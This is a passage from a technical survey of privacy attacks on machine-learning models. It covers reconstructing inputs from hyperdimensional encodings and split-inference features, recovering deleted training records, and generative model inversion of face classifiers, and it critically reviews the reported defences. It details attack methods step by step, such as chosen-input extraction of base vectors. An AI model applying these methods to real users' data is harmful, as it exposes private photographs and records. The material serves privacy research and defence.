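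exp(−σ_b² ‖F − F′‖² / 2)

For two images at a distance of 5, the similarity between their encodings is 0.61 when σ_b = 0.2 and practically zero when σ_b = 1. At σ_b = 1, the classifier would therefore treat two examples of the same class as unrelated. In the DP-HD tests, which also added privacy noise, accuracy reached 97.6 per cent with σ_b near 0.2 but stayed below 15 per cent with σ_b = 1, the setting that best hides the image.

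In their decoding experiment, Jalil Piran and colleagues assumed the angles were unambiguous and applied the averaging decoder to them. The decoder reconstructed low-resolution images at 21.52, 31.96 and 41.94 decibels with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 dimensions respectively. For medium-resolution images, the figure rose from 17.08 decibels with 1,000 dimensions to 37.65 with 100,000, and for high-resolution images it reached 33.17 with 100,000.

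Each tenfold increase in D adds about 10 decibels, as the crosstalk formula predicts when the variance is proportional to 1/D. Jalil Piran and colleagues conclude that detailed images need very long hypervectors to preserve their information. That holds for the averaging decoder, but least squares, given the same unambiguous angles, would remove the crosstalk once D reached the number of pixels. The experiment assumes the angles are already resolved, whereas an attacker facing a real cosine encoder has to resolve them first. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker can avoid this problem by training a decoder on pairs of images and hypervectors.

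### Recovering training records from class vectors

Class vectors are sums, and an attacker can take sums apart. Suppose a hospital publishes a classifier, deletes one patient's record on request, and publishes a new classifier trained on the remaining records. Only one class vector has changed, and

C_old − C_new = H(deleted record)

The attacker decodes this hypervector like any other and has the patient's record. The patient's request for deletion is what exposed it.

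If the hospital deletes several records from one class together, the subtraction gives the sum of their hypervectors, which a linear decoder turns into the sum of the records. With a linear encoder, least squares also turns a whole class vector into the sum of all the training records in the class, and dividing by their number gives the average record. For handwritten digits the average is a blurred digit, but for a class made up of one person's photographs it may well be a recognisable face. This is model inversion in the strict sense, and it needs only one published model and no search. It doesn't work with cosine encoders, where the hypervectors in a sum don't combine into the hypervector of an average image.

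When the training sets of two models differ by one record, subtracting one model from the other still leaves a single hypervector. Jalil Piran and colleagues decode it by splitting the D equations into groups just large enough to solve, solving each group and averaging the answers. This seems a poor choice, because a square set of random equations is sometimes close to unsolvable and then magnifies small errors. A single least-squares fit to all the equations would avoid that.

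After retraining, subtracting one model from the other no longer isolates the deleted record's hypervector. Without that record, the classifier makes different mistakes on other examples, so the two models differ by a mixture of many added and subtracted hypervectors. Khaleghi, Yu and colleagues scaled every hypervector to a length of at most 1 and found that leaving out one record moved the retrained model by a distance of about 20 to 43. This doesn't make the retrained model private. A larger change takes more noise to hide, and they criticise the 2020 paper for setting its noise as if only one hypervector could change.

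PRID, an attack that Hernández-Cano, Cammarota and Imani published in 2021, starts from the trained model and an input the attacker already has. Ma, Zhang and Jiao (2023) explain in *Robust Hyperdimensional Computing Against Cyber Attacks and Hardware Errors* that PRID treats decoding as regression, fitting the features so that their encoding matches the observed hypervector. On handwritten digits, Khaleghi, Yu and colleagues cite a PSNR of about 51 decibels for PRID and 250 for their own method. Both look perfect to the eye, since even 51 decibels means a typical error of 0.3 per cent of the brightness range.

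PRID also describes how to turn a blurred class average into something more like a training example. The attacker decodes the class vector, replaces some features of their own input with the decoded ones, and looks for replacements that raise its similarity to the class vector. A second version replaces dimensions of the hypervector instead of features. The result is sharper than an average because much of it comes from the attacker's real image.

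But a high similarity score is weak evidence that the attacker has found an actual training record. With a linear encoder, the class average is the input most similar to the class vector. A rising score therefore means that the image is becoming more typical of its class, and the details that make it look like an individual may have come from the attacker's own input. According to Ma and colleagues, PRID's defences, which add noise to unimportant dimensions and round the model, cut leakage by up to 81 per cent while reducing accuracy by about 2.1 per cent.

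### When the attacker doesn't know the base vectors

All these decoders need the base vectors, so a designer might hope to protect inputs by keeping them secret. With a linear encoder this fails against anyone who can submit inputs and see the hypervectors. An image that is white in pixel i and black everywhere else has the hypervector

H = 1 × B_i + 0 = B_i

and 784 such images reveal all 784 base vectors. Training a decoder from matched pairs usually takes far more data, because the attacker doesn't know the form of the encoder.

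Khaleghi, Yu and colleagues extend the attack to level vectors. The attacker submits a uniformly grey image and slowly raises its brightness. The hypervector changes whenever the brightness crosses into the next level, and the entries that change are those where the two level vectors differ. A further 784 images, each with one more white pixel than the last, give enough linear equations to solve for the base vectors. These may differ from the designer's vectors, but they produce identical hypervectors, so the attack still works. For the version with rotation, one image per level is enough once the attacker has found the levels.

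Duan, Ren and Xu (2022), in *HDLock*, consider an attacker who can read the base vectors from a device's memory but doesn't know which vector belongs to which pixel, because the device keeps that mapping in a small secure memory. The encoder sums the vectors and outputs only the signs. The attacker submits an image in which only the first pixel is white, then simulates the encoder with each of the 784 vectors assigned to that pixel and keeps the one whose output best matches the device's. The order of the black pixels doesn't affect the sum, so the attacker doesn't need to know it. Recovering the whole mapping takes about 784², or 610,000, guesses. On five datasets the attack took at most about two hours on an ordinary processor.

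The HDLock defence builds each pixel's vector by multiplying two stored vectors after rotating each by a secret amount. An attacker would have to guess both vectors and both rotations, which takes 4.81 × 10¹⁶ guesses for the digits. Encoding takes 21 per cent longer with this defence.

That number is how many guesses it takes to find the secret recipe, but an attacker who only wants to decode other people's inputs doesn't need the recipe. If the encoder outputs full numbers, the attacker can submit two images that differ only in the first pixel and subtract the hypervectors. The difference contains that pixel's finished vector in every entry where the level vectors for black and white differ, and the other entries don't depend on the pixel. About 785 images would be enough to do this for the whole encoder, though an encoder that outputs only signs would require more. HDLock may still protect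 the designer's intellectual property, but the number of guesses is a poor measure of users' privacy.

An attacker who can't submit inputs may still obtain some leaked pairs of inputs and their encodings. If the encoder is linear and noiseless and its inputs have d dimensions, d pairs with linearly independent inputs are enough to determine it. With fewer, the attacker can determine only how it encodes linear combinations of the leaked inputs.

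*A 65nm Privacy-preserving Neuromorphic Encoder with 7.13 nJ Efficiency* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip that encodes muscle and movement signals using base vectors derived from tiny manufacturing differences between transistors. The chip stores no list of these vectors for an attacker to read, and every chip has different vectors, so pairs collected on one don't help against another. It handles up to 64 features and 1,024 dimensions. In a simulated attack, 100 leaked pairs were not enough to reconstruct the signals. The reconstructions improved with more pairs, although Cheng and colleagues say they would never match those of an authorised user.

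For a noiseless linear encoder with 64 features, 64 independent pairs would have been enough, so something else must have held the attacker back. This may be because the chip encodes several successive readings and multiplies the results, which makes the hypervector a product instead of a sum. Neighbouring readings of a body signal also resemble each other, so 100 pairs may contain far fewer than 100 independent inputs. Neither obstacle looks permanent, and a curve that rises with every additional pair is weak support for the word "never". An attacker who has the victim's chip could also fix all but one of the readings, which makes the encoder linear in the remaining one, and then recover the base vectors with chosen inputs.

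## Recovering inputs from neural-network features and outputs

A neural-network encoder has no formula for its inverse. Its layers mix pixels together, set negative values to zero and often keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so many different images can end up with the same representation. An attacker has to find an image that fits the observed representation and fill in the details that the representation doesn't determine. The three main methods differ mostly in how they fill in those details.

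### Searching for an image with the same features

He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, treated the attack on split inference as a search. (Despite the title, this is feature reconstruction.) The attacker starts with an arbitrary image x and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to lower

‖E(x) − z‖² + λ · TV(x)

where E is the encoder and z is the victim's representation. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets how much smoothness counts.

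The search requires the encoder's weights but no training data, and it may take thousands of steps per image. *DRAG* notes that white-box access has become a more reasonable assumption because many services now build on a frozen public encoder.

Smoothness is a crude prior that can favour unrealistic images. Suppose an encoder outputs only the larger of two neighbouring pixels, and that in real photographs an output of 0.8 always comes from an edge, with the pixels equally often (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). If the attacker observes 0.8, the search will settle on (0.8, 0.8) because it matches the representation exactly and has no variation, even though no real photograph contains it.

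### Training a decoder

Training a decoder on matched pairs requires only query access. The decoder only has to be trained once, and it can then reconstruct each victim's image in a single pass. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, cite about 5 milliseconds per image for an early decoder and 6 seconds for an early search.

A decoder that minimises squared error produces blurry images because it learns to return the average of all the images that fit the observed output. For the two pixels above, that average is (0.5, 0.5), which turns the edge into uniform grey. The encoder would output 0.5 for this reconstruction instead of the observed 0.8.

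Decoders also rely on the layout of the representation. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and computes one vector, called a token, for each. *Position Matters* reports that shuffling the tokens before sending them cut a standard decoder's average SSIM from 0.700 to 0.246. But each token still held traces of its patch's original position, and a second network could learn to put the tokens back in order, so the standard decoder's failure was poor evidence that the information was gone.

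Another defence is to corrupt the pairs a decoder learns from. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) propose returning slightly altered scores that keep the same top class but mislead any decoder trained on them.

### Searching among realistic images

A generative model G turns a list of numbers w into a realistic image. The attacker can search over w instead of over pixels, and minimise

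‖E(G(w)) − z‖²

so that every candidate looks like a photograph. In the two-pixel example this gives either (0.8, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.8). The edge is sharp, but half the time it is on the wrong side.

The average squared error per pixel is 0.09 for the decoder's grey smear and 0.18 for the sharp edge. In general, an image sampled from those that fit, according to their probability, has twice the expected squared error of their average, which lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels. A defender who measures only PSNR may therefore rate the more revealing attack as the weaker one.

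The method needs a generator that can produce the victim's kind of image. The search can also get stuck, and the usual version needs the encoder's weights.

### Progressive feature optimisation

*Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that loosens the constraints on its search as it proceeds. The attack uses StyleGAN2, a face generator built as a chain of blocks, whose early blocks control overall appearance and later ones local detail. GLASS, an earlier attack, adjusts only the generator's input, so it can reach only images that the generator would produce by itself.

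The progressive attack starts in the same way. The attacker samples many random inputs to the generator, improves them until the resulting face roughly matches the observed representation, and runs the first block. From then on the attacker treats the block's output h as adjustable too, and lowers

‖E(G_rest(h, w)) − z‖² + α · TV(G_rest(h, w))

where G_rest is the remaining part of the generator and α weights the smoothness term. The attacker then runs the next block and repeats the process, until only the last block remains. At each stage h must stay close to its starting value h⁰, within a limit Σ|h − h⁰| ≤ r. Without this limit the search could find numbers that match the representation but no longer make a face.

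The main target was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, which predicted the attractiveness of faces in 64 × 64-pixel photographs. Qiu and colleagues trained it on 80,525 photographs of 3,000 celebrities from the CelebA dataset and trained the generator on photographs of other celebrities. They divided the network into six blocks and attacked it at three successive split points. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

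| Attack | Access | Split 1 | Split 2 | Split 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature matching with smoothness | weights | 24.1 | 21.3 | 14.1 |
| Feature matching with a network as prior | weights | 28.9 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| Trained decoder | queries | 25.1 | 23.0 | 20.8 |
| GLASS | weights | 29.3 | 25.5 | 20.3 |
| Progressive attack | weights | 33.1 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Progressive attack, generator trained on another face dataset | weights | 31.9 | 24.9 | 18.9 |
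| Progressive attack without gradients | queries | 19.3 | 17.5 | 14.3 |

The progressive attack scores highest in every comparison, but its lead over the next-best method shrinks from 3.8 decibels at the first split to 1.0 at the third, where the next-best method is the plain decoder. Qiu and colleagues give no score for the average face, so it is unclear whether 14 decibels is better than guessing.

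The query-only version of the attack replaces the gradients with a trial-and-error optimiser, and was compared only with GLASS under the same restriction. The trained decoder, which also needs only queries, beats this version by about 6 decibels at every split, so an attacker without the weights would do better to train a decoder.

The limit on h matters more in deeper layers. At the first split, adjusting the block outputs without a limit raised PSNR from 28.3 to 32.2 decibels, and adding the limit raised it to 33.1. At the second split, adjusting them without a limit gained nothing, while adjusting them with the limit gained 2.9 decibels. A possible explanation is that deeper representations determine less of the image, so an unlimited search has more ways to reach a wrong image.

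Qiu and colleagues also attacked a larger network, ResNet-152, on photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, using a generator trained on a different face dataset. The progressive attack reached a PSNR of 21.6, 19.5 and 16.0 decibels at the three splits, and GLASS reached 19.4, 17.0 and 15.8. At the deepest split, the progressive attack's more elaborate search gained only 0.2 decibels.

They report results against three defences, all at the first split:

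| Defence | What it does | GLASS | Progressive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.3 | 33.1 |
| DISCO | zeroes selected channels of the representation | 28.9 | 31.2 |
| Siamese | trains the encoder to resist inversion, using paired networks | 28.8 | 29.1 |
| NoPeek | trains the encoder to make representations less informative about the input | 21.2 | 22.4 |

Only NoPeek made a large difference, and it left the progressive attack about as accurate as it was on the undefended network at the third split. DISCO removed only a tenth of the channels in this test, so the result does not show what heavier pruning would do. Qiu and colleagues also do not report how much each defence reduced the classifier's accuracy, so the defences cannot be ranked fairly.

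### Generative attacks that need only queries

More recent attacks combine a trained decoder with a public image generator, so they need neither the encoder's weights nor a long search for each image. Generators such as Stable Diffusion work on compressed codes, which a fixed network converts into pictures. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) describes FIA-Flow, an attack in which one network translates the victim's representation into such a code. Decoding this code directly would give a blurred picture, so a second network, adapted from the generator, first corrects the code in one step. This second network has learned the direction from these rough codes to the codes of real photographs.

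FIA-Flow needs few queries. On the last stage of ResNet-50, a common image network, it reached 20.3 decibels after training on 4,096 pairs and 19.0 after training on 128. A per-customer query limit would have to be very strict to stop it.

*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) improved on FIA-Flow by modelling uncertainty explicitly. The first network predicts a code for the image and how far each part of the code might be off, including which errors in neighbouring parts tend to occur together. These predictions define a distribution, from which the attacker draws a code at random. A second network then moves the code towards a realistic image in small steps, taking the victim model's representation as an input at every step.

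They trained on 68,410 pairs and compared attacks on five modern networks using LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares two images by the features a standard vision network computes from them, with lower scores meaning a closer match. On ConvNeXt, an image classifier, their attack scored 0.171 and FIA-Flow scored 0.186 at its best. Their attack also had the better LPIPS score on the other four networks. FIA-Flow had the higher PSNR.

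This attack produces blurrier or more detailed reconstructions depending on how many steps the second network takes. With a single large step, the network returns roughly the average of the images that fit. These reconstructions had a PSNR of 21.9 decibels, and an ordinary segmentation program scored 38 per cent at finding the original objects in them. With 20 evaluations of the network, PSNR fell to 20.8 decibels but the segmentation score rose to 66 per cent.

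Perera and colleagues also trained and tested the attack on representations that the device had altered before sending. DISCO, a purpose-built defence, reduced the classifier's accuracy by 2.0 percentage points at a pruning ratio of 0.4 and lowered the attacker's segmentation score from 66 to 60 per cent. Heavy JPEG compression of the representation reduced accuracy by only 0.8 points and lowered the attacker's score to 38 per cent. JPEG compression therefore gave more protection with less loss of accuracy, though this compares only one setting of each defence. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) compares compression with principal components, which has a similar aim, with a trained autoencoder.

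### Depth and the number of dimensions

Attackers recover less from deeper layers, but the decline is uneven. When Ren and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 after each of its four stages, the reconstructions had PSNRs of 30.0, 29.7, 26.3 and 20.3 decibels. Another ResNet-50 correctly identified the object in 71, 71, 70 and 37 per cent of them. Running three stages on the user's device instead of one would therefore require much more computation there but hide almost nothing more about what the photograph shows.

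The representation also shrinks from one stage to the next. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the four stages of ResNet-50 output about 803,000, 401,000, 201,000 and 100,000 numbers. Only the last representation is smaller than the photograph. Size and depth change together, so the shorter representation may not be the reason the attack weakens.

A vision transformer makes it possible to separate depth from size. CLIP-ViT-B/16, a widely used public encoder, divides the same photograph into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers at every layer. That makes 150,528 numbers throughout, exactly as many as the photograph has. (It also computes one extra vector for the image as a whole.)

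*DRAG* attacks this encoder with a diffusion model, which creates an image from noise in many small steps. At each step the attacker estimates what the finished image will look like, runs the estimate through the encoder, and steers the process to bring the encoder's output closer to the victim's representation. The table compares *DRAG* with other attacks by multi-scale SSIM, which is SSIM calculated at several resolutions. The test set had only ten images from each of three datasets.

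| Layer | Feature matching with smoothness | Trained decoder | Diffusion search | Diffusion search, model trained on bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Every attack reconstructs the image less accurately from deeper layers, although the number of dimensions stays the same. The later layers must be discarding information about the image or storing it in a form that is harder to decode. The number of dimensions is therefore a poor guide to leakage, at least when it is as large as it is here.

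The table also shows that relying on one weak attack can be misleading. A defender who tried only feature matching would see 0.39 at layer 12 and might judge the representation fairly safe, but the trained decoder recovers much more of the structure from the same features.

### Detail from the features and detail from the prior

A sharp reconstruction contains both details that the representation determined and details that the generator added to fit. The difference matters to the victim. If the generator added the face in the background, the attacker has learned nothing about who was there and may suspect a stranger.

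Changing the prior helps show whether recovered detail comes from the representation or from the prior. The last column of the table gives results for ordinary photographs reconstructed with a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms. This makes no real difference at layers 0 and 3, so the detail recovered there must come from the representation. At layer 12 the score falls from 0.67 to 0.40. Similarly, training the progressive attack's generator on a different face dataset lowered reconstruction quality by 1.2 decibels at the first split, 2.5 at the second and 2.9 at the third.

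At layer 12, the trained decoder scores 0.74 without a generator, so the representation still holds much of the image's structure, which the search with the bedroom model evidently failed to find. The fall at this layer is therefore not all due to invented detail. Changing the prior affects how hard the search is as well as which details are invented.

Running the same attack with and without its generative step is a cleaner test. On the last stage of ResNet-50, Ren and colleagues measured a pixel similarity to the original of 20.36 decibels without the step and 20.31 with it, so the added texture did not make the pixels more accurate. But the share of reconstructions that the classifier labelled correctly rose from 4.4 to 36.8 per cent with the step. A random guess among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, so the generator can't have supplied the category by luck and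 must have used category information in the representation.

The size of that rise is less certain, because the scoring classifier was the same type of network as the one under attack, and Ho and colleagues showed that such classifiers easily accept images that look wrong to other observers. Ren and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model that can process images, describe each original and reconstruction. The main object in the two descriptions matched in 6.3 per cent of cases without the generative step and 18.0 per cent with it. When the generator took ten steps instead of one, the match rate rose to 38.3 per cent, while PSNR fell to 19.2 decibels.

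An auditor could also test what a representation contains, without seeing the original image, by running the attack by Perera and colleagues several times with different random draws. Each draw gives a different image for the same representation. If the text on a background sign changes with every draw, the representation probably didn't determine that text. Agreement between draws is weaker evidence that the representation contains a detail, since any face generator will draw two eyes whether or not the representation contains them.

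### Reconstructing a photograph from its scores

The scores are usually the smallest representation that a service returns. Yang and colleagues attacked a classifier that recognised 530 people from greyscale photographs of 64 × 64 pixels. It returned one score per person, so there were about an eighth as many scores as pixels. They trained a decoder on 195,727 photographs of other celebrities and the classifier's scores for them. The decoder could then use the full list of scores to reconstruct recognisable faces of people who were not in its training data.

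The classifier's scores add up to 1, and most are tiny. The difference between 0.001 and 0.0001 can carry information about whom the face resembles, but it has almost no effect on a decoder that takes the raw scores as input. Yang and colleagues therefore gave the decoder the logarithms of the scores, which spread out the small values.

Many services return only the highest few scores. Yang and colleagues simulated this by keeping the m largest and setting the rest to zero, so that with m = 2,

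(0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) becomes (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0)

A decoder trained on full lists produced meaningless images when it received shortened ones. This could easily pass for a successful defence. But the attacker knows that the service shortens its lists, and can train the decoder to minimise

average of ‖a − D(trunc_m(F(a)))‖²

where a is a public photograph, F(a) is the classifier's list of scores, trunc_m shortens it and D is the decoder. With this change, the faces were recognisable even at m = 10.

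The reconstructions lost detail. One victim's photograph showed the face from the side. With 10 or 50 scores, the decoder produced a likeness of the same person but filled in the most typical pose, a front view. With 100 scores, it reproduced the side view.

This is close to a controlled test of output length, because the classifier, public photographs and decoder design stayed the same while the number of scores changed. The evidence is visual, though. Yang and colleagues show randomly chosen examples and give no identity score for each length, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the likeness is lost between 530 scores and 10. They also trained classifiers on 10, 50 or 100 people instead of 530, and the reconstructed faces were more generic when there were fewer people. That comparison is less controlled, since a classifier trained on ten people may learn different features as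 well as return fewer scores.

The ten highest scores carry information beyond their values, because their positions show which ten of the 530 people the face most resembles. There are about 2⁶⁹ possible sets of ten, so the positions can add up to 69 bits. In practice they add less, since some people look alike and tend to appear together. With only one score, the attacker has just the class and a single number. The decoder then performs model inversion, drawing much the same face for every photograph of that class.

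The decoder's training data had a large effect on reconstruction error. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues trained a decoder on the classifier's own training photographs and measured an error of 0.107 on new photographs. Adding the public celebrity photographs reduced this to 0.0083. The first decoder had probably overfitted, and a defender who tested only that one would have greatly underestimated how much could be recovered from the scores. Training the classifier and decoder together, as a malicious developer could, gave about the same error, 0.0085, but lowered classification accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

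### Face templates and text

A stored face template is a short vector with no spatial layout, so the attack by Perera and colleagues doesn't apply to it directly, because that attack relies on each part of the representation corresponding to a part of the image. Attackers mainly recover identity from templates, as in the attack by Han and colleagues. Face recognition training makes this likely because it gives different photographs of one person similar templates. The templates must therefore preserve identity, but pose, lighting and background are of little use. Features from earlier layers can hold all of this information, and *DecoyFace* (2026) concludes from *DRAG* and FIA-Flow that such features are enough to recover identifiable faces when a recognition system uses split inference.

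According to *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026), researchers have also reconstructed users' text prompts, both from a language model's intermediate embeddings and from its final output. A text attack has to choose particular words, since it can't average candidate sentences the way an image attack can blur candidate images together. An attacker who can query the encoder can also check a guess by encoding it, because the right text reproduces the observed embedding exactly if the encoder adds no noise.

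## Recovering what the training data of a class looked like

An attacker who has the model and a label, such as the name of a person a face classifier recognises, can try to recover what the training data for that label looked like without intercepting anyone's representation or scores. They search for an image to which the classifier would give that label, and hope it resembles the photographs the developer trained on.

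### The objective, and why it needs a generator

The attacker searches over the input w of a generative model G, called the latent code (many papers write z), and minimises

−log s_c(G(w)) + λ · R(w)

where s_c is the score the classifier gives to the target class c. The first term, the identity loss, falls as the classifier becomes more confident. R penalises implausible images, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. According to the survey *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (2024), R often comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell real photographs from generated ones.

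Without G, the attacker has to search over pixels directly, as in the 2015 attack. A colour photograph of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values between 0 and 1. Suppose raising any one value by 1 would change the classifier's raw score for the target name by 0.1, up for some values and down for others. If the attacker shifts every value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, the picture looks unchanged, but the score rises by 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.1, or about 12.3. That multiplies the odds of the target name by more than 200,000. The search finds faint patterns like this long before it finds a face.

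Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Revealer*, introduced the generator in an attack called GMI. They trained three face classifiers on 30,000 photographs of 1,000 celebrities, and the generator on photographs of other people. The pixel search produced meaningless patterns that the classifiers still labelled correctly. A separate classifier used for scoring recognised none of these patterns, but it recognised 28, 44 and 46 per cent of the faces GMI produced from the three classifiers.

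Zhang and colleagues ran the generator without the classifier as a baseline for their attack, GMI. The resulting faces looked realistic but scored 0 per cent, so the likenesses GMI produced must have come from the classifier. In another test, the attacker had a photograph of the target with the centre of the face masked. The generator alone then scored 34 per cent and GMI scored 78 to 82 per cent, so part of GMI's success in that test did not come from the classifier.

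They proved that, for an ideal attacker, a more predictive model leaks more. Let U be the average amount by which the secret part of an input raises the log-probability that the model gives to the correct label. An attacker who knows how common each secret value is can apply Bayes' rule, much as in the warfarin attack:

p(secret | label) ∝ p_model(label | secret) · p(secret)

The distance between this estimate and the true distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, equals a constant minus U. The constant doesn't depend on the model, so a higher U always means a better estimate. But the theorem applies to an attacker who can weigh every possible secret, while real attackers have to search for one image at a time.

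### Four obstacles and the attacks that removed them

GMI needed a generator trained on photographs similar to the private ones, and it worked only at low resolution. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) replaced this generator with a pretrained StyleGAN2, which an attacker can download and use against many classifiers.

They also changed the identity loss. The gradient of −log s_c with respect to the target's raw score is s_c − 1. At a score of 0.5 this is −0.5, but at 0.99 it is −0.01, and the image almost stops changing. A poor starting face may therefore reach a high score and keep most of its original features. Struppek and colleagues used the Poincaré distance instead:

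d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)))

Here u is the list of raw scores, scaled so that their absolute values sum to 1, and v is a list with 0.9999 for the target class and 0 elsewhere. When u is close to v, both factors in the denominator are tiny, so small differences between u and v still count.

The attacker generates 2,000 random faces, optimises the 200 with the highest scores for the target, and keeps the 50 whose scores hold up best under 100 random crops. Against a ResNet-18 that recognised the 530 people in the FaceScrub dataset, attack accuracy was 88 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for GMI. On a larger network, the full attack reached 94 per cent. Going back to the logarithmic loss cut this to 76 per cent, and skipping the final selection cut it to 80. The 88 and 94 per cent figures therefore cover only the quarter of the optimised images that the attacker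 judged best. Adding a discriminator penalty lowered accuracy to 79 per cent, so with a strong enough generator the attacker can set the penalty's weight, λ, to zero.

The logarithmic loss may not be as poor as that comparison suggests. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) went back to using it, both in its ordinary form and in a variant whose gradient doesn't vanish, and made the attack's steps ten times larger. The best version raised attack accuracy against undefended ResNet-152 classifiers from 82 to 97 per cent on FaceScrub and from 46 to 70 per cent on CelebA. The FaceScrub figure is among the highest reported, but Struppek and colleagues had already reached 81 per cent on CelebA against a classifier of the same type.

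Another obstacle is overfitting. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes reconstructions that fit the random quirks of one network's weights instead of the person's features. Its attack, LOMMA, uses only the target's raw score, because the logarithmic loss can also fall when the other classes' scores fall. The attacker also trains a few other networks to imitate the classifier on public images, and looks for a face that they all classify as the target, since the copies are unlikely to share every quirk of the original. In a test on a ResNet-152, *MIBench* (2024) found that adding three such copies raised the attack's accuracy from 89 to 95 per cent.

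The scoring classifier can share the quirks too, so its scores are weak evidence that LOMMA solved the problem. The multimodal judge used by Ho and colleagues is a better check. Across six pairings of classifier and generator data, it accepted between 7 and 17 percentage points more of LOMMA's faces than of those from KED-MI, an earlier attack, so at least part of the improvement is real.

The remaining obstacle is a generator trained on faces unlike those the classifier was trained on. *A Closer Look at GAN Priors* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presented IF-GMI, which searches the generator block by block, like the progressive attack on split inference, but works from a class label instead of a victim's representation. On a ResNet-18, 34 per cent of IF-GMI's faces passed Ho and colleagues' judge, compared with 28 per cent for Plug & Play. Almost none of IF-GMI's faces passed when the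 generator had been trained on artworks, although IF-GMI was meant to overcome this sort of mismatch.

The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* describes a different remedy, PPDG-MI. The attacker retrains the generator on the most stable of their own reconstructions, so that it gradually produces more faces that resemble the private ones.

### When inversion succeeds: a geometric account

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain what the generator does to the search. The images that G can produce form a curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images. Let g be the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels. The attacker can change only w, so a small step moves the image by about

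−η · J Jᵀ g

where η is the step size and the matrix J records how each pixel responds to each number in w. This movement always lies along the surface.

For example, suppose a generator produces two-pixel images whose pixels are always equal, so that its Jacobian J is the column (1, 1). If the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels is g = (3, −1), then Jᵀg = 2 and a descent step moves the image in the direction −(2, 2). The gradient is the sum of (1, 1), which lies along the surface of images the generator can produce, and (2, −2), which would make the pixels differ. The generator removes the second part, which in a real attack contains most of the faint patterns that ruin a search over pixels.

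Peng and colleagues define an alignment score as the length of the part of g along the surface divided by the length of g. In the example it is √2/√10, or 0.45. If the surface has k dimensions and the image has d values, a random direction scores about √(k/d), which is 0.14 for k = 256 and d = 12,288. Two ordinary face classifiers scored about 0.15 and 0.18 on photographs, so very little of their gradients pointed towards other plausible faces.

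Their hypothesis is that a classifier leaks more when its gradients are better aligned. To test it, they retrained a face classifier to raise its alignment score, and attacked several versions:

| Classifier | Alignment score | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

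Attack accuracy first rose by less than 3 points, while alignment nearly doubled, and then fell. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to classifier C's lower test accuracy. This is plausible, but test accuracy fell throughout, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of alignment.

An attack derived from the theory gives it stronger support. At each step the attacker makes 50 slightly cropped, flipped or rotated copies of the current face and averages their gradients. Patterns that depend on exact pixel positions tend to cancel, while changes that make the face more like the target add up. Adding this step to Plug & Play against a ResNet-18 raised attack accuracy from 81.5 to 93.8 per cent on FaceScrub and from 86.1 to 91.3 per cent on CelebA, but the attack took about 1.6 times as long. Averaging may instead work simply by reducing overfitting, in which case the geometric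 theory would be one way of describing that older problem.

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, reach a related conclusion from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered almost invisibly so that a classifier mislabels them. A classifier can rely on visible features, such as the shape of a nose, or on faint patterns that also predict the class but that a tiny alteration destroys. They trained ten networks and pushed five of them towards the faint patterns. Attack accuracy was 84 per cent for the ordinary five and 6.5 per cent for the five pushed towards faint patterns. Smith and colleagues suggest that the two explanations may be connected, since a classifier that relies on visible features should have gradients that point along the surface of plausible faces.

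In a regression on 18 networks, Torp and colleagues also found that resistance to adversarial examples predicted leakage almost perfectly, and that test accuracy added little to the prediction. The estimated effect of one extra point of test accuracy was −0.01 points of leakage, give or take 1.03. The data are therefore compatible with a substantial effect in either direction, including the one expected from the theorem that more predictive models leak more.

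### Attacks that see only scores or labels

Without the weights, an attacker can't compute g and has to get information by querying the classifier. *From Head to Tail* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMILE, an attack that sharply reduces the number of queries needed. The attacker submits 2,500 generated faces, records the scores, and trains a local copy of the classifier on them. They then run a white-box attack on the copy, which requires no further queries, and use the resulting face as the starting point for a trial-and-error search of 1,000 queries on the real service.

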